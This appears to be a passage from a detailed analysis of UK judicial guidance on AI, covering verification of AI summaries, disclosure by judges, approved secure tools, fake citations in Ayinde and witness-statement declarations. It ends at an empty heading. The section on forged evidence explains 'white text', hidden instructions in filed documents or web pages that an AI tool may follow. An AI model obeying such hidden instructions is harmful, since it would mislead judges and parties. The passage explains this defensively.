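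If the check is light, some errors will get through. ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI* describes two reasons in its article on guidelines for American judges from the Sedona Conference, a legal research body. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without examining it critically. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour an answer that fits what one already believes. Confirmation bias is a particular danger for a judge who has formed a provisional view of a witness and then receives an AI summary that supports it.

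The guidelines warn about these biases but do not measure them. Courts have some evidence from lawyers' work that checking can fail. In his April 2026 speech, Birss discussed an Upper Tribunal decision, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, about two cases in which legal representatives had used AI for research and drafting and put fake citations before the tribunal. The representatives had a professional duty to check, and a fake citation is about the easiest AI error to find.

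This is good evidence that a duty to check doesn't ensure that people check. It doesn't show much about how well people check when they try, because these lawyers may never have looked the cases up. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch in time. A better way to measure how well judges check would be to plant errors in summaries of real files and record how many the judges find and how long they take. The errors would need to include omitted qualifications and incidents as well as invented facts. The randomised trial that Solovey and her colleagues proposed could be designed this way.

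Better software may not solve the problem either, if people check less carefully when they seldom find anything wrong. For example, a tool might make a serious error in 100 of every 1,000 summaries, and judges might catch 80% of them, missing 20. If a later version makes only 20 errors, but judges have come to trust it and catch only 30%, they miss 14. The tool then makes 80% fewer errors, but the number reaching judges' work falls by only 30%.

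The judiciary is starting with lower-risk uses and finding out how much checking each one needs. According to the position statement, the pilots tested the reliability of the tools and, rightly, "the degree of human checking required". If that degree varies between tasks, "reviewed, verified and approved" cannot mean the same exhaustive comparison for an email and a witness statement. The rule makes more sense if it means that the judge always takes all three steps, in a depth that suits the risk.

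Neither press report gives any results from the pilots, so the reports are no guide to how thoroughly a summary should be checked. The term "lower-risk" may not suit redaction, one of the pilot tasks, because the judiciary cannot undo a mistake once a name is public. A bad summary can do less damage if the judge reads the file anyway.

### What judges have to tell the parties

The parties to a case cannot see whether any of this checking took place, and usually will not know that there was any AI output to check. All three editions of the Guidance say that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. This principle is older than AI, since judges have never had to list the textbooks they opened or the colleagues they talked to. But the next sentence in each edition calls generative AI a potentially useful secondary tool, so the judiciary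 clearly meant the principle to cover it.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the Guidance does not specify any. It does not discourage judges from disclosing their use of AI, so they can choose whether to do so.

Transparency has become more prominent since 2023, in the sense of openness about the judiciary's tools and rules. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a sentence to the introduction saying that it publishes the Guidance online to promote "transparency, open justice and public confidence". Open justice is the principle that courts should do their work where the public can see it. The position statement has similar language. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports a duty to tell the parties in a particular case that AI was used. A litigant can therefore look up the rules on judges' use of AI, but has no general right to know how the judge in their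 own case used it.

### VP Evans v HMRC

One judge, Christopher McNall, has voluntarily disclosed his use of AI. His decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), released by the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) on 22 August 2025, ends with eight paragraphs headed "The use of AI", in which he wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind.

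The eleven appeals were about capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake before interest. McNall was deciding whether HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had to hand over five categories of documents the taxpayers wanted, not who owed the tax. HMRC said it had already searched properly and disclosed 417 documents. McNall found some substance in the complaint that the search had been inadequate. He ordered a further search for four of the categories, narrowing two of them, and refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal documents and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

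He used AI "principally" to summarise the documents, and not for legal research. He treated the summaries only as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He explained that the application suited AI because it was a separate procedural matter that both sides had agreed he could decide on paper, and their positions were entirely in their written submissions. He had also heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order were "entirely mine".

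No rule required McNall to disclose any of this. He repeated the Guidance's sentence about preparatory work and said it seemed appropriate, in this case, to explain what he had done. It was the first decision in which he had used AI, which was probably part of the reason. He relied partly on a 2024 practice direction for permission to use AI. In it, the Senior President of Tribunals encouraged the use of "any tools and techniques that are available" to help produce decisions swiftly. He also overstated the Guidance by saying it had "mandated" the use of Copilot Chat. The April 2025 edition only told judges that the tool was available and secure.

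This was a suitable case for using AI. McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, called the decision unremarkable in all other respects, and an unremarkable decision made on the papers is a good place to begin using AI. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) treated it as an example of how judges might approach these tools. The features McNall identified are also a good test for other cases, because they exclude disputed evidence, where a summary does the most harm.

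McNall's disclosure omits some details of how he used AI. The word "principally" suggests that AI did something else too, but he did not say what. He described Copilot Chat at length but did not explicitly say that he used it. The phrase "first draft" implies that the summaries became part of the decision, but he did not identify the passages. He listed five sets of submissions that he had "considered" with their enclosures, but did not say whether he read them before the summaries or how he compared the two. The rule on reading the underlying documents came two months later, in October 2025. His account would probably satisfy the position statement's three verbs, but the parties have only his own statement as evidence that he checked.

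### For and against a duty to disclose

A general duty to disclose AI use would give the parties a chance to catch mistakes the judge missed. They know the file best, and each has a strong incentive to find errors in the account of its own case. Judges in the higher courts often send the lawyers a draft judgment so that they can correct slips. If a note said that AI had summarised the submissions, the lawyers would know what to check most carefully. Disclosure works best before the decision is final. In VP Evans, the judge explained the use of AI in the decision itself, when the main remedy left was to ask for permission to appeal.

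Disclosure would also make the duty to verify easier to enforce. At present a judge could ignore that duty for years without anyone finding out, unless an error was obvious.

The Guidance also raises a question of fairness. A judge who suspects that a litigant in person has used a chatbot may ask about it and about any checks the litigant made, but the litigant has no matching right to question the judge. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts should declare AI use in preparing their evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because a judge's preparatory notes, unlike a witness's words, are not evidence. Still, the public may find it odd if everyone in the courtroom except the judge has to answer questions about AI.

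Opponents of disclosure can reply that a judgment already discloses the judge's reasons, which are what matter. If the reasons are wrong, the losing party can appeal, whether the mistake came from Copilot or the judge. McNall cited an Upper Tribunal case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, for the principle that a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". A reader can apply that test without knowing which software the judge used.

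That reply was more persuasive before generative AI. Readers used to be able to recognise a badly reasoned judgment from its text, but a chatbot can now write several pages that weigh both sides, reach a firm conclusion and may look like independent judgment. As AI prose becomes more convincing, it gets harder to tell from a fair reading who did the thinking.

The practical objections are harder to answer. AI is now part of search engines, email and word processors, so a duty to declare every use would soon add the same meaningless sentence to every judgment. Birss would have to declare even his consistency check. Losing parties might demand to see the judge's prompts and the tool's answers, which would start a second dispute and expose the judge's private deliberations. Some judges might give up useful tools to avoid these problems. In the United States, *Judicial use of generative AI*,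 from the National Center for State Courts, lists negative public perception among the risks, though it treats disclosure as a possible help with transparency.

These objections are strong against a duty to declare every use of AI, but much weaker against a narrow duty. A narrow duty could require judges to disclose when AI has summarised or analysed the evidence or the parties' arguments, or has written text that appears in the judgment, but not when they used it for spelling, emails or a final check for contradictions. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a chronology that the judge rewrote completely. But the duty would apply where errors are hardest to see and where the parties are best placed to find them. Most judges could write a shorter note than McNall's, provided they added whether they read the documents before or after the summary, which he left out.

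## Approved tools and the protection of confidential information

Court files can contain medical records, trade secrets and the addresses of people in hiding. A judge who uploads a file to an AI tool gives a copy to whoever runs the tool, and checking the tool's output does not retrieve it. In 2023 the judiciary addressed this risk by warning judges about chatbots, and by October 2026 it had a rule about which tools they may use.

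### The warnings of December 2023

In the December 2023 Guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges not to enter information into a public chatbot unless it was already in the public domain. They should treat anything they typed as "published to all the world", because the chatbots stored every question and could use the information to answer other people. They should also turn off the chat history where they could, which ChatGPT and Google Bard allowed but Bing Chat did not yet. Judges should refuse any phone app's request for access to information on the device, and should use work devices and work email addresses.

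The explanation about memory is simplified. A public chatbot does not normally pass one user's words directly to another. The company stores the conversation, its staff may read some of it, and the company may use the text to train a later model, which could occasionally reproduce a passage. A stranger is unlikely to receive a particular witness statement, but the judge cannot find out whether this has happened, so treating every upload as publication is a sensible working rule.

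The advice on paid subscriptions was weaker. The judiciary told judges who had a paid subscription to use it, because paid versions were "generally more secure". Protection depends on the contract, however, and AI companies have often reserved the right to train on individual subscribers' conversations unless the subscribers opt out. The judiciary repeated its advice in April 2025 and dropped it that October.

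### Copilot Chat

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary introduced Copilot Chat in three short paragraphs of the April 2025 edition of the Guidance. Judges could open it through eJudiciary, their own IT platform, in Microsoft's Edge browser or the Microsoft 365 Copilot application. The tool had "enterprise data protection", and anything a judge submitted while signed into an eJudiciary account was secure and would not become public. The rest of the Guidance also applied to Copilot Chat. These paragraphs did not cover where or for how long Microsoft stored the data, or whether the tool could search the web.

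The condition about signing in is easy to overlook. Microsoft has several products called Copilot, including a free public one, and a judge could open the wrong one in the same browser. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reported that McNall, the tax judge who disclosed his use of AI, repeated the condition in his decision.

The judiciary narrowed its general warning once judges had a private tool. The December 2023 guidance told them to treat "all AI tools" as capable of making public whatever they entered. In April 2025 the judiciary changed this to "all public AI tools", which allowed judges to put confidential papers into Copilot Chat.

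The advice on public chatbots became slightly stricter. The judiciary explained that turning off the chat history should mean that the company does not train on a conversation and deletes it after 30 days, but that judges should still assume they were disclosing any data they entered.

### What changed in October 2025

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary announced that the October 2025 edition included "further advice on confidentiality" and directions for reporting accidental disclosures, but the text added little on either. Judges had been required to report disclosures of personal data as data incidents since December 2023. The section on confidentiality is the same as in the April edition, apart from a corrected typing error and the updated name for Gemini.

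The main changes were to the advice on security. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary removed the section on Copilot Chat and the advice about paid subscriptions and work email addresses. It kept the rule on work devices and added an instruction: "Before using an AI tool, ensure that it is secure."

That instruction is stricter than anything in the April edition, but a judge would struggle to follow it without help, because judges cannot inspect a company's servers and few have time to read its data terms. The October edition also no longer named the one tool that the judiciary had described as secure, although judges still had it. In November 2025 Sackman told Parliament that judicial office holders and Ministry of Justice civil servants had secure versions of Copilot. She added that the deployment had been through a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to people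 whose personal data a system will handle.

### What happens to an uploaded document

Under the position statement, judges may use only approved tools. Rose and Scottish Legal News both list three features an approved tool must have: UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access. Both reports paraphrase the rule and neither defines these terms, so this section relies on their ordinary meaning in the industry.

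Suppose the family judge from the earlier example uploads the mother's witness statement and asks for a summary. The file travels over an encrypted connection to a data centre, where software extracts the text and passes it to the language model with the judge's request. The model writes a summary, which appears on the judge's screen. The system may keep the statement, the request and the summary for between a few hours and several years. If web search is on, the tool may also send a query to a search engine before it answers.

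**UK data residency** means that the provider keeps the stored copies in the United Kingdom. Without it, the mother's statement might be stored abroad, where a foreign court could order the operator to hand it over, and British data protection law would require extra safeguards for the transfer. Even with UK residency, American authorities with a warrant can demand data from Microsoft, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that a US company controls, wherever the company stores it. The risk is tiny in an ordinary family case but more serious in a dispute that involves a foreign state or an American criminal investigation.

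A provider can also store data in one country and run the model in another. It is unclear whether the judiciary's rule covers both.

**Enterprise data protection** is Microsoft's term for a set of mainly contractual commitments to organisations. Microsoft promises to encrypt their data, keep it apart from other customers' data, handle it only on the customer's instructions and not train its underlying models on it. The last promise deals with the main danger in the December 2023 warnings, because the mother's statement never becomes training material for a model that strangers use. The promises do not protect against a hacker stealing the judge's password or the judge emailing the summary to the wrong person.

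These protections also do little to stop people inside the organisation from seeing confidential information they shouldn't. For example, the version of Copilot that lets Birss and other leadership judges search their emails and files could make a confidential document in a badly protected shared folder much easier to find.

Staff who administer an organisation's AI system can often retrieve what its users typed. HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice helped build one of the two secure systems that Birss described in his April 2026 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Government departments are parties to many cases, and a judge hearing a claim against a minister would reasonably want to know which officials, if any, could read a draft judgment in the system's records. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions a rule on this, and the three features don't establish whether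 officials have this access.

**Disabled web access** stops information from leaving the system in search queries. If the judge asked whether the father's conduct was typical of controlling behaviour, a tool with web access might send the village, his job as a vet and the allegation to a search company outside the protected system. Disabling access also keeps outside material away from the judge. Web pages can contain hidden instructions for AI tools, much like white text. They can also contain local gossip about the father, which the judge should not take into account because neither side has put it in evidence or had a chance to answer it.

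Turning off web access does not remove hidden text from the documents the parties file. It also does not remove what the model learned in training, which may include years of press coverage if a party is famous.

### The cost of turning off the web

A language model without web access can draw only on its training data and what the user gives it. If the Court of Appeal changed the law on controlling behaviour last week, the tool will describe the old law, probably without indicating that it has changed. It also cannot open a judgment to confirm that a case exists.

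When a judge already knows about a new judgment, the restriction adds only a few minutes' work, because the judge can download the judgment, upload it and ask for a summary. More seriously, the tool cannot alert the judge to a decision the judge has never heard of. But the Guidance advises against using AI to find unfamiliar law, so judges who follow it lose less than a solicitor would under the same restriction.

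Web access would not have made legal research safe either. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal judges used Google's AI search to look up *Horleston*, a non-existent Court of Appeal case that an immigration adviser had cited. When they reworded the question, they got several different panels that had supposedly decided the case, all made up of judges who could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

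A closed, up-to-date legal database would give the tool current law without connecting it to the open web. The position statement, as reported, neither allows nor forbids this. The judiciary and the Ministry will have to settle this question before the Crown Court trial of AI research assistants that Scottish Legal News reported.

If web access was already off in the judges' Copilot, that might also explain why the part-time judge whom Rozenberg quoted found it poor at locating sources of law.

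### How much choice judges still have

| Document | Which tools are safe for confidential papers | Who decides that a tool is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, December 2023 | None | Nobody; judges assume that no tool is |
| Guidance, April 2025 | Copilot Chat, when signed into eJudiciary | The judiciary, for that one tool |
| Guidance, October 2025 | No tool named | Each judge, who must "ensure that it is secure" |
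| Position statement, October 2026 | Approved tools, which are also the only ones allowed for judicial purposes | The institution, before judges receive the tool |

In his April 2026 speech, Birss left each judge to decide whether to use AI, but said that a judge "should only use a system which they are sure is secure". He presented this as part of the Guidance. It is a strict reading of the October 2025 edition, which tells judges to ensure that a tool is secure but also advises them on using public chatbots.

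The security requirement was about a year old when the position statement appeared, and Birss had already described it as a limit on which systems judges should use. The statement added a list of required features and moved the choice of tools from the judge to the institution, where a steering group assesses new ones.

The rule leaves judges free to decide whether to use AI, and neither press report suggests that they must. But it narrows their choice of tool. In April 2026, a judge who had studied the contract for a specialist legal AI product and was sure that it was secure could have used it and still complied with everything Birss had said. Since October, the judge's confidence has not been enough, because the product must be approved.

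Having the institution approve tools is reasonable, even though judges may have to wait longer for better ones. Security depends on contracts and technical settings, which the institution can check once for thousands of judges. Most of them would otherwise be guessing whether a tool was secure.

McNall's claim that judges had to use a private AI tool was wrong in 2025, but it is nearly correct under the position statement.

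The limits of "judicial purposes" are less clear. Shortly before his speech, Birss asked the public version of ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who had broken his window. He was testing the chatbot with made-up facts for a talk, and the rule presumably still allows that. Ordinary web searches are harder to classify. The Upper Tribunal pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, since Google search includes AI-written answers. A judge who looks up a medical term while writing a judgment and reads the AI answer has, on a literal reading of the rule, used an unapproved tool for a judicial purpose. The judiciary probably did not intend to ban this, but it should clarify the point, because judges are likely to make such searches every day.

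The judiciary does not appear to have published a list of approved tools. The nearest thing to one is in Birss's speech, where he said the judiciary was satisfied that two systems were secure: a version of Copilot available to all judges in England and Wales, and a system, which he did not name, that HMCTS and the Ministry had developed in-house. Both are probably on any list that exists, although he spoke almost six months before the approved-tool rule. Publishing the list would do little harm, since Birss and Sackman have already made the main product public, and it would let litigants find out which companies might hold their documents.

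### The Upper Tribunal on confidentiality and privilege

The Upper Tribunal case, best known for its fake citations, also contains the first judicial comment in England and Wales on the legal consequences of putting confidential papers into a public chatbot. The adviser who had cited *Horleston* told the judges that he had pasted draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded Home Office decision letters to get summaries. He now realised that this was a data breach, and said he would inform the clients and his regulators.

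The tribunal observed that putting such documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, and so breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which is a client's right to keep communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court. It added that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

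The decision is dated 17 November 2025, but the tribunal did not publish it until 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette. In March, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said in *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools* (2026) that it believed this was the first reported case in England and Wales to consider how public AI tools might affect privilege. The firm said it was unclear what arguments the tribunal had heard on the issue, and expected other courts to examine it in more detail. Osborne Clarke's *UK Knowledge Collection* (2026) noted that the tribunal's comment does not bind the High Court but is likely to be persuasive.

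The tribunal's terms are confusing. "Open source" normally describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, whereas ChatGPT is a closed commercial product that the public can use. An open-source model running on a court's own computers could be among the safest tools available, but the tribunal's warning, read literally, would cover it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) distinguished more usefully between platforms that keep and use what people upload and those that do not.

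Lawyers have also questioned whether uploading a document puts it in the public domain. Fields argued in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens inside an AI tool should change how barristers read the decision. Hogan Lovells made a related criticism of the judiciary's Guidance, calling it cautious but arguably too simple to treat all public tools as unsafe. The firm argued that it would seem odd if police who demanded the records could get a lawyer's exchanges with a public chatbot but not those with a business version of the same model, provided no outsider could see either.

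The critics are right that an upload is not like publication in a newspaper, since nobody can look up the adviser's letters on ChatGPT. But the tribunal didn't need to treat the upload as publication to find a breach of confidence, because giving a client's papers to an outside company without permission is probably enough. The tribunal's claim about privilege is more doubtful, since English law sometimes allows a person to show a document to one outsider and keep it privileged against everyone else. In his speech, Birss accepted that there may be more to say about what happens to information in public systems, but said that "one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved".

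The tribunal addressed its observation to lawyers and regulated advisers, who owe duties to clients and answer to a regulator, so it does not apply directly to judges. It said that uploads like the adviser's should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. But under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner has no power over judges acting in a judicial capacity, which helps explain why the Guidance directs judges to the Judicial Office instead.

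Even so, the reasoning supports the judiciary's rules. If a solicitor breaches confidence by giving ChatGPT one client's letters, a judge who gives it the whole court file has exposed the papers of both sides, neither of which chose the judge. The tribunal's praise for Copilot also fits the judiciary's choice of tool, as long as the judge uses the secure version.

Judges sometimes have to read a document to decide whether it is privileged and can be withheld from the other side. The worst case would be a judge uploading such a document to a public chatbot. The judge could not waive the privilege by doing this, because it belongs to the client. But privilege depends on confidentiality, and on the tribunal's reasoning, the upload would have destroyed that confidentiality. The other side could then argue that there was nothing left to protect. A court would probably reject that argument, but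 the client would still have to pay lawyers to answer it.

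## AI in the material that parties and witnesses put before the court

The last numbered heading in the Guidance concerns other people's use of AI, so it matters even to a judge who never uses a chatbot. Most of the advice dates from December 2023, with a few additions in 2025.

### Signs that a chatbot wrote a submission

The five signs from 2023 are:

- unfamiliar cases or citations, sometimes American
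- two sides citing different bodies of case law on the same issue
- arguments that do not fit the judge's understanding of the law
- American spelling or overseas cases
- text that seems persuasive but contains obvious errors of substance

The sixth sign, added in October 2025, is text left over from a chatbot conversation, such as the user's prompt or a stock refusal beginning "as an AI language model".

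Only the sixth sign is direct evidence of AI. The others mostly indicate poor legal research, which was a problem before chatbots, and American spelling may come from a spellchecker on the wrong setting. They are also least useful for detecting the best AI text, because a litigant with a strong model in late 2026 may well file an argument in British spelling that cites real English cases.

That matters less, since a correct argument does no harm just because a chatbot wrote it. A more serious gap is that a judge may miss a plausible false citation in a field they do not know well, where most of the real cases are unfamiliar too.

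### What judges ask lawyers and litigants in person

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says that lawyers who use AI responsibly do not generally need to mention it, although this "is dependent upon context". A judge may remind individual lawyers of their duties and ask them to confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot. In its 2023 guidance, the judiciary said judges might need to give these reminders until the profession got used to the technology, and it kept that sentence in the October 2025 version.

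The advice on litigants in person is more sympathetic. A chatbot may be the only help they have, and they rarely have the skills to check its legal information. The judge should ask whether they used AI and what checks, if any, they made, and tell them that they are responsible for what they put to the court. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added this last instruction in April 2025.

A litigant can look up a judgment online for free, but a warning about responsibility will not help them work out whether a real judgment supports their argument.

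### Ayinde v Haringey

Lawyers have far better means of checking, but some do not use them. The best-known English example is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court decided on 6 June 2025. The claimant was homeless and was challenging the council's failure to house him. His barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist, including *El Gendi v Camden*, which had a realistic High Court reference number. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the claimant's solicitors dismissed the errors as cosmetic. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the solicitors to pay £2,000 each.

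The barrister denied using AI. The High Court concluded that the barrister had either deliberately included false citations or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it. It found that the conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because the barrister was so junior. It also referred the barrister to the Bar's regulator. The same judgment covered a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

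In the judgment, Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, set out the court's powers, which range from a public rebuke to a referral to the police. She also warned that guidance alone was not enough. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes her view that lawyers' use of AI needs "an appropriate degree of oversight" and a regulatory framework.

The council's lawyers exposed the false cases in *Ayinde* by trying to look them up, without needing to know whether AI had produced them. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person in court able to check the cases.

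### Forged evidence and white text

The Guidance has warned about forged evidence since 2023. It says that AI can now produce fake text, images and video, and that judges should be aware of the challenge deepfakes pose, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of real people. The judiciary adds that courts have always had to deal with "forgeries, and allegations of forgery". It does not explain how to recognise a deepfake or when to call an expert.

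In civil cases the judge depends heavily on the other side to challenge fake documents. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a party who receives a document in disclosure, the exchange of relevant documents before trial, accepts that it is genuine unless they give notice that they want it proved. A litigant in person may not know this rule. False allegations of forgery are also a problem, because someone confronted with a damaging but real recording can now claim that AI made it. A judge who has learned to be suspicious of recordings could be too ready to believe that claim.

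The October 2025 edition of the Guidance was the first to mention white text, and gave it a glossary entry. White text is hidden text, usually white type on a white page. A document file stores letters separately from their colour, and software that extracts the text for an AI tool usually ignores the colour. The language model therefore receives the hidden text in the same form as the rest, and may follow it as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the document. A judge can often find white text by selecting everything in the file and pasting it into a plain document, although the Guidance does not mention this.

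White text works only if someone gives the document to an AI tool, whereas a forged photograph can mislead any reader. People will therefore have more to gain from planting white text as judges and lawyers use AI for more of their summarising.

The position statement appears to leave all this advice unchanged. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the statement sets out expectations for AI tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary", and neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports anything in it about the use of AI by parties or witnesses. The October 2025 edition therefore continues to apply on these points.

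### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Guidance helps judges respond to suspicious documents, but it cannot require parties to declare their use of AI when they file documents. The Civil Justice Council has been considering whether the court rules should do so. According to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, it agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group, chaired by Birss and with members from the Bar Council and the Law Society, on lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents.

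The group published its interim report on 17 February 2026. The key proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, was that lawyers should declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of trial witness statements. It built on Practice Direction 57AC, which requires trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts to be in the witness's own words, as Pinsent Masons explained. The group found it "difficult to see" how a lawyer could comply with the direction while using AI to generate text. Under the proposal, generating content would include altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence, according to Reed Smith.

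An update followed in the summer (on 30 June according to Reed Smith, in July according to the legal press). It reported a strong consensus that lawyers' existing professional duties were enough to govern the use of AI in pleadings, skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case) and other advocacy. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) said this direction should reassure insurers and lawyers who were building AI into their work. Witness statements caused more concern. Some in the sector feared that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

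The final report of 29 October 2026 made 15 recommendations. The table sets its main proposals beside the existing rules for judges.

| Who | May AI shape the substance? | What they would have to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Witness of fact | No | That AI has not "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content |
| Expert witness | Yes | Where AI has generated or influenced the report's substance, in enough detail for others to test it |
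| Lawyer, in statements of case and skeleton arguments | Yes | Nothing |
| Litigant in person | Not settled | Not settled; the group wants urgent work on this |
| Judge, under the existing rules | Only without displacing the judge's own reasoning and assessment of evidence | Nothing |

An expert witness could use AI and explain how in the declaration. A witness of fact, who gives evidence about what happened, could not truthfully sign the declaration if AI had affected the substance of the evidence, so it would in effect ban AI from affecting the substance. Witnesses of fact could still use any particular tool, as Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. A lawyer who signs a statement would not need to make a declaration unless giving evidence as a witness of fact.

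Suppose someone who saw a van hit a cyclist writes, "it came out quite fast, I think", and a chatbot rewrites this as "the van emerged at excessive speed". The new sentence is clearer, but it expresses more certainty than the witness had and adds a judgment about the driving that the witness never made. The judge could not discover this from the statement, though the other side might bring it out in cross-examination if they thought to ask.

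An AI-written legal argument does not create this problem. The opponent can answer it, the judge can look up the cases, and it does not matter whether the lawyer composed the words. A named lawyer is also responsible for it and can face the sanctions in *Ayinde*. Birss told a conference of legal regulators that sparing lawyers was "the right way to go" and that enforcing their duties was the regulators' job. The group also rejected proposals to require lawyers to name their AI tools and parties to ask permission before using AI.

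Both sides of this argument can cite *Ayinde*. The barrister already had a duty not to mislead the court, so a sceptic could say that the duty failed. But a declaration would probably have failed too, since the barrister denied using AI even when the court asked.

### What counts as influence

The weakest part of the proposal for witnesses of fact is the word "influenced". Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino report the test, but none defines the word. The February proposal at least described the kinds of change it covered.

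Correcting a witness's spelling with AI presumably would not count, and having a chatbot rewrite the account clearly would. Other cases are harder. A solicitor might use AI to transcribe an interview and then draft the statement from the transcript, or show the witness an AI-made chronology that prompts them to remember a date. A witness might discuss the accident with ChatGPT weeks before meeting a solicitor. AI would not then have been used on the document, but the conversation could have changed the witness's memory more than any editing would, possibly without the witness realising.

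Witnesses may also not know whether their lawyers used AI, because solicitors often draft the statement from an interview and send it to the witness to sign. The February proposal had the lawyers make the declaration, but the October version has the witness make it, so the witness would have to ask the lawyers whether they had used AI.

A person who makes a false statement in a witness statement without honestly believing it can be in contempt of court. Honest belief would protect a witness who misunderstood the word "influenced", but cautious law firms would probably avoid using AI for witness statements altogether. That would defeat the purpose of the group's decision to let people choose their tools. A short list of permitted uses in the practice direction, including transcription and spelling, would solve much of the problem.

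### What has to happen before the proposals bind anyone

None of the recommendations has legal force. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction and change the rules on expert evidence. The Lord Chancellor would have to agree to the rule change, and Parliament could annul it. The practice direction would normally need the Lord Chancellor's approval but would not go through Parliament. The group also wants the practice direction to explain the existing sanctions for misusing AI, and wants the professional regulators to consider joint guidance.

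The proposals have a good chance of being adopted, because Birss now chairs the committee that would have to act on them. They would cover only civil cases, so they would not apply to the mother's statement in the invented family case. The Guidance, by contrast, applies to judges in every court and tribunal.

Judges can ask about the use of AI without waiting for new rules. By early November, a judge had already instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, in line with the council's recommendation (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

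### A page limit for litigants in person

Litigants in person were outside the working group's terms of reference, but so many consultees raised them that the group called for guidance "as a matter of urgency". Birss had already proposed a page limit at the regulators' conference, as Rose (2026) reported on 2 October in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*. Litigants in person would have perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they wanted. One had recently filed a 300-page skeleton argument. At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read it, compared with ten minutes for five pages.

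Birss said that many of these litigants would never see a real lawyer, and that the material they produced with AI often made their case more clearly and included more relevant points than they would have managed alone. He also worried that AI could hide a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A confused person's papers used to be muddled, which alerted the judge that the person might need someone to conduct the case for them.

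A page limit has the advantage that nobody needs to prove who or what wrote the document. The higher courts already have limits, and Birss said of extending them, "I propose to do it." Exhibits are a possible loophole, since a chatbot could easily move 295 pages of argument into an appendix. Cutting a long story to five pages is also hard without training, so the limit might encourage more litigants to use AI, which could be good if the five pages are accurate. The limit would not reduce the number of new claims, which was Briggs's main concern.

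### Why witnesses would declare and judges do not

Birss issued the position statement within three weeks of completing the working group's report, but the two documents set different standards for judges and witnesses. A witness of fact would have to keep AI from influencing the substance of the evidence and declare having done so. A judge must keep AI from displacing judicial reasoning, which is a looser test, and has no general duty to tell the parties about any use of AI. Birss has reworded draft judgments after Copilot pointed out inconsistencies, whereas a witness who changed an account because a chatbot had found a contradiction in it could not sign the proposed declaration.

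The difference is justified for witnesses of fact. Their evidence is useful because it comes from their own memory. Once AI has altered it, the court may have no original to compare it with. An inconsistency in that evidence may show that the witness is unsure, whereas a judgment is meant to be consistent. A judgment is valuable for its reasons, which the parties can read and an appeal court can overturn.

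Experts are harder to distinguish from judges, because they too give reasoned opinions that others can criticise. The working group asks experts to declare AI use so that opposing parties and the court can test their evidence. The other side can cross-examine an expert about a declaration, but nobody can cross-examine a judge, and letting losing parties do so would threaten judicial independence. That is a good reason not to question judges about their methods, but a weaker one against a narrow duty to disclose AI summaries of the evidence, because a judge could include a note in a draft judgment without being questioned about it.

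## Pilots, the steering group and the role of government

Because the parties cannot question a judge about an AI tool, they have to rely on whoever tested it before the judge received it. Under the position statement, judges oversee that testing through pilots and a steering group chaired by Birss. But HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice supply the technology, and both have their own AI plans.

### From proposal to courtroom

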